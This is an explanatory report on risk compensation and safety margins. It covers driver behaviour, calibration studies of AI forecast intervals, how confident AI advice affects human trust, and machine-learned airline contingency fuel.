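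People may also offset a safety gain by driving more. UT Austin's *Do Autonomous Driving Features Really Make Roads Safer?* (2022) reports that drivers with these features said they drove further than similar drivers without them. Maheshri and colleagues used odometer readings and found no significant difference in distance. Odometers are more reliable than memory, but the two studies also looked at different drivers.

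Drivers suffer most from relying on these systems when the systems fail. Vrolix describes a simulator experiment with adaptive cruise control that kept a set distance from moving traffic but could not detect a stationary queue. Drivers using it braked too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it, even though the researchers had told them about this limit. In another experiment, four of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed.

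### The case against full compensation

The evidence fits Wilde's version of the theory less well than Peltzman's. US road deaths per head have roughly halved since the early 1970s, while cars and roads became much safer. The ILO Encyclopaedia's account, which dates from the 1990s, defended the theory by saying that accidents per head had shown no downward trend over the century, although accidents per kilometre had fallen greatly. That defence is weaker now. A supporter could reply that the target level of risk fell, perhaps because people became richer and valued their lives more. But the researcher Rune Elvik objected that the theory does not explain how to measure the target. Without a separate measure, any fall in deaths can be counted as a fall in the target, so no accident record could prove the theory wrong.

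Some evidence fits Wilde's idea that perceived risk matters. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries dropped sharply, apparently because drivers expected danger and took care. The accident rate returned to its old level within about a year. Studies of Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 also suggest an offset of about 1, since safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to use added safety to drive faster, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary drivers.

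### How a forecast differs from a seat belt

A seat belt reduces the harm of a crash whatever the driver expects. A flood or demand forecast only changes what people expect, so it helps them only if they act on it. A smaller safety margin may therefore be the rational response to a better forecast.

An offset of 1 means failure for a seat belt, but it is the right result for the hospital storeroom. If the manager keeps the old margin after the AI forecast arrives, the chance of a shortage falls from 1% to 0.1% and the offset is 0. If the manager fits the margin to the forecast's true error, the chance returns to 1% and the offset is 1, but this is the cheapest choice. A better forecast doesn't change the cost of a shortage or a surplus, so the best protection level stays the same, and Wilde's fixed target is good advice here.

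Problems start when the offset is above 1. If the manager trusts the supplier's error figure, the chance of a shortage rises to 6% and the offset is about 6.6.

The calculation assumes that the manager counts all the harm a shortage causes. If the manager leaves out harm to patients, a margin that looks right for the storeroom's budget can still be too small. Similarly, driving faster can be worth the risk to a driver but not to a pedestrian.

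Two studies of drivers come close to testing a forecast, because the only change was that drivers got better information. In Israel, engineers made green lights blink for the last two or three seconds to warn that the signal was about to change. Crashes increased. Some drivers decided early to go through and then had to stop, which led to more rear-end collisions, and Evans suspects that drivers used the warning to beat the red light. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along randomly chosen stretches of road, 548 kilometres in all, to help drivers see the road at night. Drivers went faster in the dark, and there was no sign that the accident rate fell. Both studies concern split-second decisions, so they are only a rough guide to how a planner uses a weekly forecast.

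Planners may be more likely than drivers to reduce their margins. Vrolix reports four conditions from the researcher James Hedlund that make compensation likely: people notice the measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change, and they are free to do so. A manager with a new AI forecast usually meets all four. The manager also gets less feedback than a driver. In Wilde's thermostat model, people correct a wrong estimate of risk because they eventually notice the accidents. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a lasting gap between target and actual risk is possible if people consistently misjudge the actual risk. The manager of a storeroom that should run short once in two years has very little chance to notice such an error.

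### Why a margin shrinks

A smaller margin after a better forecast can have three causes, which need different remedies. The safety-stock rule helps separate them because z reflects how much protection the manager wants, while σ reflects the errors the manager expects.

A rational manager keeps z the same and uses the true σ. The saline manager who checks the new errors, finds a σ of 75 and cuts the margin to 174 bags is acting rationally. Lowering z can also be rational if a shortage would do less harm than before, for example because a supplier now delivers the same day.

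People who misread a forecast's error keep the same z but use too small a σ. The manager who believes the supplier's figure of 50 wants 99% protection and wrongly thinks the storeroom has it. At Grand Forks, many people took a 49-foot forecast as a maximum, which amounts to using a σ of zero on the upper side. Experiments with AI advice can test whether people notice such mistakes, and the remedy is to give them a correct error figure in a form they understand.

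Pressure to save money lowers z. The manager may know that the true σ is 75 and still order 116 extra bags because the finance director wants the stock halved. The new software then becomes the stated reason for a cut the director wanted anyway. A better error figure will not restore this margin, because the manager already has one. Wilde's proposals fit this case better because they aim to change what people gain from taking a risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety programmes, which found that incentives and recognition generally worked better than engineering improvements. It also warns that workers under incentive schemes report fewer minor accidents, and storeroom staff rewarded for avoiding shortages might likewise stop recording small ones.

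Ideally, an investigator would ask the manager to set the margin again after seeing the true error. If the margin grows, the manager had misread the error. If it stays too small, pressure is the likelier cause. Records alone are less reliable, because pressure can also affect which σ the manager accepts. A manager who needs a smaller margin has little reason to question an optimistic σ from the supplier, and the records will then look like an honest mistake.

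## How often AI error ranges are too narrow, and whether people notice

A manager who accepts a supplier's optimistic error figure may not know it is optimistic. Researchers can check how often AI systems give such figures by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a system's stated ranges. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have mostly done badly on this test, although the newest ones have come close to their stated coverage on one kind of forecast. Experiments suggest that people judge AI advice partly by how exact and confident it sounds.

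### Ranges that language models write

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as how large the silver shortage would be in 2025. The answers became public between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models could search about 320,000 news articles before answering. No model's intervals contained the true answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last at 61.5%.

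These shortfalls are about as large as the one in the storeroom example. Intervals built from the supplier's figure would contain about 73% of outcomes instead of 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6's intervals contained 73.6% in the test. A planner who stocks up to the top of a 90% interval expects demand to exceed it 5% of the time. If the misses fall evenly above and below the range, outcomes would exceed the top of Gemini's intervals about 10% of the time and DeepSeek's about 19%.

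Most models' ranges contained the correct answer for more than 80% of questions with answers between 1 and 10, but for fewer than 65% of questions with answers above 100,000. On those larger answers, several models' ranges were right less than half the time. Every model tended to give wider ranges where its central estimate was further off, but they were still too narrow. Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions that a model answered after one round of searching to 65% after five rounds. Harder questions probably took more searches, so a long search is a poor reason to trust a range.

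Coverage also fell when the researchers did not specify 90% in the request, from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6. Many users probably ask without specifying a probability. In one example, GPT-5.1 forecast that greater Montreal would have about 4.76 million people in 2027 and gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million without a probability. A planner cannot check the coverage of such a range, and the test suggests it will be narrower than a 90% interval.

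Qin and Andriushchenko also compared requests for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, and found that the shortfall grew with the level requested. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme version of this using questions from a school science competition that ask for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. Intervals that should have contained 99% of the answers contained about 65% on average. For GPT-4o mini, requesting a higher level made little difference. Its 90% intervals contained 63% of the answers, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%.

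This is a problem for anyone who needs a high protection level. If the misses are split evenly above and below the interval, the top of a 99% interval would be too low about one time in six, instead of the intended one in 200.

Epstein and colleagues offer an explanation they call the perception tunnel. If a model's probabilities for the possible answers are reasonable, but each reply uses only a slice containing 65% of the total probability, then its 99% interval covers 99% of that slice, or 64% of the total, and its 90% interval covers 59%. This would produce the flat pattern in the results, though the researchers assumed this mechanism rather than observing it. Another of their tests gives it some support. When they calculated ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o mini assigned to each answer, instead of asking it for a range, coverage rose to between 85% and 90%. The model's probabilities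 were more spread out than the ranges it wrote. The models in this study were small and are now several generations old.

### Better results on economics and football

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) found much better coverage in newer models. Vivalt gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments, and asked them to predict the effect of each treatment with an 80% interval. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. For five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, the intervals contained the measured effect between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. The figure for the sixth, GPT-5.1, was 65.3%, the only one below 80% by a statistically significant margin. Wider intervals also tended to go with larger errors, so a wide interval gave users some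 warning that the prediction might be far off.

The evidence for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is thinner than the number of questions suggests. Only 21 papers came out late enough to test it fairly, and a model that misjudges one result in a paper is likely to misjudge others in it. With so few papers, the test could easily miss a shortfall of several points. Vivalt also acknowledges that experiments with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

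GPT-6 Astra did far worse in *CausalDS* (2026), a test of AI agents that estimate cause and effect from data. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 46% of the time. Interval calibration was the weakest area for every model in the test. Some intervals missed because they were too narrow, and others because the central estimate was wrong. Each run had at most a few dozen tasks of this kind, so 46% is a rough figure, though still far below 95%.

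Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, found that four AI models were underconfident rather than overconfident. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, the models searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. For all four, the result they rated most likely happened more often than they had predicted. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemini to 12 for Claude.

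Ding and colleagues attribute the models' underconfidence to the betting odds. The models' probabilities followed the odds almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and favourites in this tournament won 78% of the time when the odds implied about 62%. Luck may explain part of the gap, since a success rate measured over 104 matches has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The result is therefore only weak evidence that language models are cautious forecasters in general, especially for questions such as how much saline a hospital will need, where there are no betting odds to copy.

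### Weather and population forecasts

AI weather models produce a range by making several dozen forecasts for the same day, called an ensemble. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those forecasts. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems against the weather of 2022 to 2024: GenCast from Google DeepMind, AIFS-ENS from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, and NeuralGCM from Google Research. Most of the ranges were too narrow, but a few were too wide, including some of NeuralGCM's for rain and snow. The errors also varied by region. GenCast's temperature ranges were poor over the Andes and India, and those of AIFS-ENS were poor over central Africa, so a good global average is weak evidence that the ranges are reliable in a particular place.

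Coverage was worse for all three systems on extreme days, defined as days above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the days were selected by their outcome. A forecaster who always gave the 5th to 95th percentile of the local climate as the range would have 90% coverage overall but miss every extreme day. The drop therefore does not prove that the systems forecast extremes badly, but it still matters to planners because a miss on an extreme day usually does the most damage, as it did at Grand Forks. Conformal prediction brought average coverage almost exactly to the target but hardly improved it for extreme rain and snow.

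Error ranges can also be accurate on average but too narrow for some users. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that a neural network's intervals for national birth rates contained close to the stated share of outcomes on average. But the 95% intervals contained every outcome in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of outcomes in 6% of them. Planners in that 6% would have had far less protection than the average suggested. An established statistical model's intervals were also too narrow in populations with moderately low fertility, where its 80% intervals contained only about 63% of outcomes in the last five years of the forecast.

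### Why the results differ

Target coverage differed between the studies, so their shortfalls are hard to compare directly. The last column of this table puts three of them on one scale by dividing the true σ by the σ the intervals imply, assuming the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. In the storeroom example, this ratio is 1.5.

| Study | Forecasts | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | True σ ÷ implied σ |
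|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Rough estimates, small older models | 99% | about 65% | 2.8 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Numbers in the news, 11 models | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Vivalt | Economics experiments, GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% | 1.4 |
| Vivalt | Economics experiments, five newer models | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% | 0.9 to 1.1 |

Two models took both the news test and the economics test. GPT-5.1 understated its error by a factor of about 1.4 in both. Opus 4.6 understated its error by a factor of about 1.5 on the news questions but by 1.1 at most on the economics questions, so neither the task nor the model alone can explain the understatement.

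Reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model spends before it answers, may be part of the explanation. Vivalt ran the Anthropic models at their maximum setting. In a side test by Qin and Andriushchenko, higher effort raised the coverage of Opus 4.5, a close relative of Opus 4.6, from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78%. Vivalt also instructed the models to allow for both uncertainty about the true effect and chance variation in the experiment's sample.

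The subject probably helped too, because the effects of economic programmes are mostly small and similar, so past results are a good guide to the spread of new ones. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082 standard deviations, compared with 0.053 for GPT-6 Astra. Many questions about the news have no such set of similar cases.

Accurate error ranges on one task do not guarantee accurate ranges on another. GPT-6 Astra's intervals were about right for economics experiments but much too narrow for causal estimates. A hospital that wants to know how far to trust a system's ranges for saline has to check them against its own deliveries and usage.

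Half a year of weekly records is enough to check roughly whether 90% intervals are too narrow. Accurate ones should miss two or three times in 26 weeks, and ones that cover only 75% of outcomes would miss six or seven times.

### How exact numbers affect trust

People who have no such record have to judge a forecast in other ways, such as by its number of digits. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments with human advisers. In the first, participants judged supposed geography experts to be more confident when their answers had more digits. In the second, players of a game like the television show The Price Is Right preferred advisers who suggested prices such as $63 to those who suggested round prices such as $60. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes research by Danny Oppenheimer of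 UCLA, which found that people see a financial adviser who quotes a 6.4% return as more reliable than one who quotes 6%.

In the five studies in *When do you trust AI?* (2021), consumers also rated AI information more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise. Greater trust seemed to explain the effect, and its size depended on how accurate the information was and on the quality of the products the AI recommended. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, compared precise AI advice with supportive AI advice and concluded that people in risky situations care more about competence than about reassurance.

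People who know a price only roughly usually round it, so the number of digits in a human adviser's estimate is a reasonable clue to its precision. Software prints as many digits as its designers chose, so the digits in its forecasts mean very little. If the true standard deviation is 75 bags, a forecast of 1,063 is no more useful than one of 1,060, but a manager may well trust it more.

These studies measured perceived confidence, trust, and willingness to follow advice. None measured safety margins. A manager who trusts a forecast more could plausibly keep less stock, but the experiments did not test this.

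### Confident advice that is wrong

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an experiment on misleading AI confidence. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The simulated AI was right on ten of the puzzles. The researchers called its confidence calibrated when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated when the reverse was true.

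Advice with calibrated confidence raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with miscalibrated confidence raised it by 2 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Participants were much more likely to abandon their own correct answer when the AI was wrong with high confidence than when it was wrong with low confidence (0.46 versus 0.14 on the study's index of this tendency). Too little confidence also did harm, because participants often rejected correct advice labeled low-confidence.

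The comparison partly guarantees this result, because anyone who pays attention to the confidence labels will do better when they are right than when they are wrong. Participants' ratings of the advice are more revealing. They responded to how sure the AI seemed and barely noticed whether its confidence was justified. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated calibrated advice 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09, although the calibrated advice helped them ten times as much. The gap between high-confidence advice, at 2.48, and low-confidence advice, at 1.87, was larger.

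In 2024 Jingshu Li and colleagues found that when an AI's confidence was miscalibrated, people relied on it at the wrong moments and had trouble detecting the miscalibration. Telling them about it helped them notice, but they then trusted the system too little, and their decisions did not improve.

Both experiments used simple tasks, and professionals working with real data might be harder to mislead. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test of this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They reviewed the vital signs and lab results of ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. In some cases they also saw an AI system's estimate, as a percentage, of the patient's chance of soon needing emergency care, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

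Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100%, even though the patient's data were on the same screen. The notes had very little effect, even when they did not support the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This result matters for hospitals that rely on staff to spot bad forecasts from the underlying data, though a concern rating is not a safety margin.

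### Giving up a guaranteed dollar

One experiment measured something like a safety margin, because participants could keep a sure payment whatever an AI had predicted. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted a philosophical puzzle, Newcomb's paradox. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

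In the first two studies, 41% to 45% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device filled the box. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI label. Giving it up lowered earnings by 11% to 43%, depending on the prediction attributed to the AI. No AI had made any prediction, and the researchers gave participants no information about the supposed AI's accuracy.

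Some philosophers would defend the participants who gave up the dollar, because if the AI can foresee a person's choice, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it. By this reasoning, giving up the dollar earns more on average when the AI is right more than two times in three. But participants in the second study put its accuracy at about 62% on average, below that threshold. Those who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who kept it did, so a mistaken belief about its accuracy does not seem to explain their different choices.

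The effect also persisted after repeated wrong predictions. In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw after each one whether the prediction had been right. When the AI always predicted that participants would take both boxes, the share who left the dollar fell over time but was still 30.6% after five rounds, twice the 15.3% in the random condition of the second study.

The effect is not specific to AI. In a separate study with written scenarios, people made the equivalent choice in 36.6% of cases when a human expert had made the prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. The comparison with a storeroom is also loose, because these predictions were about the participant's own choice, which makes the puzzle stranger than a forecast of saline use.

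### How much stock people kept with AI advice

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the storeroom's problem. In a game based on real sales records from the retailer H&M, 69 people ordered a clothing product each week. Each sale earned a profit, and each leftover item cost money to store. A formula based on the safety-stock rule suggested an order every week. Each person was supposed to play three products, one under each of three arrangements, but some did not finish all three. The score is the profit as a share of what a player with perfect foresight would have earned.

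| Who decided the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four weeks | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's suggestion and the language model's advice and reasons | 0.534 |

People who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision earned the most, which counts against the idea that AI advice generally makes people worse at setting stock levels. Baek and colleagues report profits but not stock levels, so it is unclear whether the advice led people to keep more or less stock.

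Players departed from the AI's recommended orders in both directions. They ordered less than it recommended for a blazer in summer and more as autumn approached. For another product, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way, and the language model sometimes followed the formula. Players noticed the problem and consistently ordered more than the AI recommended. In that case, they added to the buffer because they saw a risk that the AI had missed. But they could see the missing deliveries on the screen every week, whereas a storeroom manager rarely sees a shortage.

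The researchers measured more directly how cautiously the language model itself ordered, using the share of weeks it ended with stock left over. The newsvendor rule says this share should rise with the cost of a shortage, and the target was 50%, 80% or 95% depending on the costs in each game. In a larger set of games without people, the formula ended 47%, 53% and 60% of weeks with stock left over at those targets. Delivery delays make an exact match impossible, but the formula's share did rise with the target. Gemini 3 Flash, ordering without the formula, ended 74%, 75% and 76% of weeks with stock left over. It kept almost the same buffer regardless of what a shortage cost, and GPT-5 Mini responded almost as little.

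Older models showed a similar weakness in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), where six language models played the buyers in a well-known experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) on how people order stock. For a high-profit product the best order was 225 units, and the models ordered between 117 and 184 on average. For a low-profit product the best order was 75, and they ordered between 110 and 171. The two best orders are equally far from 150, which suggests that average demand was 150. If so, the best order for the high-profit product included a margin of 75 units above average demand, while the largest average order from any model included only 34.

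None of these experiments measured people's margins both with and without a confident AI forecast, so they cannot show how much a confident forecast shrinks a margin. To measure that, researchers would have to record each person's forecast and order separately. In the inventory game, the language model recommended an order, which combined a forecast and a margin in a single number. A player who accepted the order also accepted the model's margin, which hardly depended on the cost of a shortage.

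## Airline fuel: replacing dispatchers' extra fuel with predicted quantiles

Unlike the language model in the inventory game, airlines have to keep the forecast separate from the safety margin. A flight plan lists the fuel the aircraft should burn and, on separate lines, the fuel it carries in case the plan is wrong. Some airlines have long calculated part of that margin from records of past flights, and researchers now propose predicting it with machine learning. Airlines have a strong motive to carry less fuel because it makes up as much as 25% to 30% of their operating costs, according to IATA's *Fuel Efficiency in 2026* (2026).

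### The layers of fuel

European rules divide the load into layers. The table follows EASA's *Draft Fuel Implementation Manual* (2025), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency.

| Layer | What it is for | Who decides the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi and trip fuel | The flight as planned | The airline's planning software |
| Contingency fuel | Burning more than planned | The airline, by a method the regulator accepts. The basic rule is 5% of trip fuel, and no method may give less than five minutes of holding (circling) |
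| Alternate fuel | Flying on to another airport | The rules say when a flight needs an alternate airport, and the distance to it sets the amount |
| Final reserve | The last 30 minutes of holding | The law |
| Discretionary fuel | Anything else that worries the captain | The captain |

For US domestic flights, eCFR's *§ 121.639 Fuel supply* requires enough fuel to reach the destination, then fly to the most distant alternate airport where the rules call for one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. It does not require contingency fuel. The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, decides how much to add. In both systems, crews expect to land with the final reserve unused.

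### Why dispatchers add extra

Many planning systems recommend an amount of fuel, called statistical contingency fuel, that would have been enough on 95% or 99% of similar past flights. Dispatchers usually load more. *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy) reports that three-quarters of about 570,000 flights by one large US airline in 2012 and 2013 carried at least 13 minutes of fuel beyond the 99% amount.

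Extra fuel costs money because carrying its weight burns more fuel. Most aircraft burn about one pound of fuel to carry ten pounds for 2,000 miles. On a typical flight in that study, 4.48% of the fuel burned went to carrying unused fuel. An airline could save all of that only if it knew each flight's needs in advance. Carrying fuel above the 99% figure and fuel for alternate airports that the rules did not require accounted for 1.04% of the fuel burned, or $51.7 million a year.

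Dispatchers load extra fuel partly because they consider a shortage far worse than a surplus. Kang (2017), in *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, applied the newsvendor rule to the choices of 96 dispatchers and estimated that on average they valued reserve fuel 1,200 times as highly as other fuel. That ratio corresponds to a protection level of about 99.9%, so a dispatcher with those values would find a 99% recommendation too low even if it were perfectly accurate.

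That preference can be defended on cost. *Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations* (Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that carrying 6.12 minutes of contingency fuel adds 21.93 kg to the fuel a flight burns. At the paper's price of $689 a tonne, carrying ten extra minutes of fuel costs about $25. The Kleinman Center puts the direct cost of a diversion to another airport at about $25,000, so the ten minutes save money if they prevent a diversion on more than one flight in 1,000.

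Dispatchers also distrust the recommendation itself. The software at Kang's airline grouped past flights by route and hour but not by aircraft type, although an MD-88 typically burned about seven minutes' more fuel than planned and an A319 about ten minutes' less. It also did not use the day's weather forecast.

### From past flights to a percentile

EASA's manual describes the traditional calculation:

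1. For each past flight on a route with a given type of aircraft, the airline subtracts the planned trip fuel from the fuel actually burned. It needs two years of records before it may use the method.
2. It corrects these differences for changes in take-off weight and for distance, and may give recent flights more weight.
3. It fits a bell curve to the differences and reads off the chosen percentile, commonly the 90th, 95th or 99th.
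4. It converts the result into kilograms and raises it to the five-minute minimum if necessary.

Setting extra fuel from predicted quantiles applies the safety-stock rule to fuel, and routes with erratic fuel burn need more. In EASA's example, 95% protection requires 2,593 kg on one route and 1,334 kg on another.

The percentile can depend on the flight's other safeguards. The UK CAA's *GM2 CAT.OP.MPA.181 Fuel or energy scheme* lists the 99th percentile plus 3% of trip fuel as suitable for flights under two hours. For longer flights with a suitable airport along the way, it lists the 99th percentile alone, or the 90th if the destination also has two separate runways and good weather.

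### Predicting the percentile directly

*Quantile Regression–Based Estimation of Dynamic Statistical Contingency Fuel* (Kang and Hansen, 2021) replaced the bell curve with quantile regression, which learns a quantile forecast from examples. Ordinary regression treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike. To learn the 95% quantile, quantile regression counts each minute of shortage 19 times as heavily as a minute of surplus, and for the 99% quantile, 99 times. Under the newsvendor rule, these quantiles are the right choices when a minute of shortage is 19 or 99 times as bad as a minute of surplus, so whoever picks the quantile is also judging how bad a shortage is, which the data cannot determine.

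The model's inputs include aircraft type, distance, month, past traffic on the route and the weather forecast for both airports. In Kang's dissertation, an earlier account of the work, a forecast of thunderstorms at the destination adds 6.5 minutes of fuel to the 95% quantile and 13.3 minutes to the 99% quantile. The new method predicted much better than the airline's software, whose 99% figure was slightly less accurate than predicting the same amount for every flight.

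Lothaller and colleagues, from TU Delft and the airline KLM, built a similar system from decision trees and had it show how much each factor contributes to a prediction. For one Boeing 737 flight, the model started from 5.6 minutes, added 1.5 for the usual gap between actual and planned flight times on the route, 1.4 for forecast gusts and 1.2 for wind speed, and reached 8.3 minutes after smaller adjustments. They hope that such explanations will persuade crews to add less fuel of their own. Explanations may also be legally required. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025), which predicts the 90% quantile of fuel use with readable formulas, notes that industry regulations require transparent models under human oversight.

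### One forecast, several levels of risk

Kang and Hansen estimated that their method would save the US airline between $19 million and $65 million a year. Most of that range depends on whether the airline scales the predicted quantile up for safety, and the choice between the 95% and 99% quantiles matters less, as the dissertation's results for about 74,000 flights held back from training make clear:

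| Extra fuel loaded | Flights landing with part of the reserve used | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| What dispatchers actually loaded | 0.02% | none |
| Predicted 99% quantile, scaled up for safety | 0.03% | $19.0 million |
| Predicted 99% quantile | 0.8% | $54.9 million |
| Predicted 95% quantile | 3.2% | $64.8 million |

Only the $19 million saving keeps the risk at roughly its existing level. Even that is uncertain, because 0.02% and 0.03% of the test flights are about 15 and 22 flights, too few to tell whether the risk stayed the same.

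The other rows show savings gained by reducing safety. At the roughly 620,000 flights a year that the savings imply, moving from the scaled 99% quantile to the plain one saves another $36 million and makes about 4,700 more flights land on reserve fuel, or roughly $7,700 saved per additional landing. Moving to the 95% quantile saves another $10 million and adds about 15,000 more such landings, or $660 each. An airline that considers one of these landings worse than a $660 expense should reject the 95% quantile, however good the model is. The results also count against the Kleinman Center's view that cutting extra fuel to the 99% figure would leave a large safety margin, since the plain 99% quantile made landings on reserve fuel about 40 times as common.

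Zhu and Li (2020) found the same trade-off in *Flight Time Prediction for Fuel Loading Decisions with a Deep Learning Approach*. They trained a neural network on a Hong Kong airline's 2017 flights to and from mainland China. The network cut the standard deviation of flight-time errors from 9.2 to 7.5 minutes. They then tested adding a fixed buffer of 10 or 25 minutes to its forecasts. With 10 minutes, the fleet would have burned 1.97% less fuel, but 48 of 33,677 flights would have landed on reserve fuel. With 25 minutes, the fleet would have burned 1.03% less, and one flight would have landed on reserve fuel.

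The paper values these savings at $30.3 million and $15.8 million, but both figures are about ten times too high because the calculation uses 0.32 kg as the weight of a gallon of jet fuel instead of about 3 kg. At the paper's own fuel price, the savings are about $3.2 million and $1.7 million. The narrower buffer therefore saves roughly $32,000 for each additional flight that lands on its reserve.

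Lothaller and colleagues trained their model on flights from 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the statistical method the airline has used since 1986 on about 75,000 flights from January to April 2025. They measured safety by the share of flights that landed having used some of their alternate or reserve fuel, which the airline calls an abnormal phase. With one quantile, the model matched the old method's safety and cut the fuel burned to carry unneeded contingency fuel by about 11%. With a more cautious quantile, abnormal phases fell by 22.2%. The abstract describes this second option as a smaller saving, but the results section reports no change in the fuel burned to carry the extra fuel, so the benefit is almost entirely safety. Quantiles of 98.6%, 98.8% and 99.0% all improved on the old method in both safety and fuel burned.

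The 11% amounts to 235,364 kg of fuel over four months, worth $162,236, or about $2 a flight. Kang's safest option saves about $30 a flight. Much of the gap is probably due to the baselines, since Kang measured savings against what cautious dispatchers loaded, and Lothaller and colleagues against a statistical method that already worked well. Lothaller and colleagues acknowledge that the direct savings are not large and expect the main benefit to come from crews who trust the figure and add less extra fuel.

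An airline that switched methods and kept the same percentage would change its risk without meaning to. These are the chances that the contingency fuel was too small in the Delft test:

| Margin | Stated chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, 90% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Old method, 95% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Old method, 99% | 1% | 0.6% |
| New model, 97.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| New model, 98.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
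| New model, 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The old method's margins were too small less often than their labels stated, but the new method's are too small more often. The new method is furthest off at its highest quantile, where margins were too small 2.7 times as often as stated. An airline that replaced the old method's 99% margin with the new method's 99% margin would probably see its chance of a shortage rise from 0.6% to well over 1%. Lothaller and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the two methods on actual performance.

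### Evidence from airlines in operation

All three studies replay past flights and assume that everyone loads exactly what the model recommends. Real crews may add extra fuel, which would reduce both the savings and the risk. No airline appears to have published results from using machine-learned quantiles for contingency fuel.

The closest evidence concerns taxi fuel. *Improving efficiency of Wizz Air's taxi fuel planning* (Romero Waldhorn, 2024) reports that since January 2024 the airline has planned taxi fuel at the 95th percentile predicted by a machine-learning service. At Madrid, average planned taxi fuel fell from 432 kg to 280 kg between spring 2023 and spring 2024, while average use fell from 221 kg to 197 kg. The margin above average use shrank by about 60%, from 211 kg to 83 kg. Across the airline, the number of flights that used more taxi fuel than planned fell.

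A better forecast can make a smaller margin fail less often if the old margin was too large at some airports and times and too small at others. But Romero Waldhorn manages fuel efficiency at Wizz Air and gives no figures for the overruns. Using more fuel than planned on the ground is also a minor problem, since the flight can draw on its contingency fuel.

### Rare events and the legal reserve

A route with three flights a day produces about 2,190 records in two years. Only about 22 of them lie beyond the 99% level, and about two beyond the 99.9% level that dispatchers seem to want. Machine learning helps by pooling data from different routes, so that data from a storm at one airport can be used in the forecast for another.

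A quantile model cannot learn from flights that are missing from the records. The software at Kang's airline left out diverted flights, which often need the most fuel. Lothaller and colleagues removed flights whose figures were extremely unusual for their route and aircraft type. They set a loose threshold to keep odd but plausible flights, though a filter that removes recording errors can also remove a few real emergencies.

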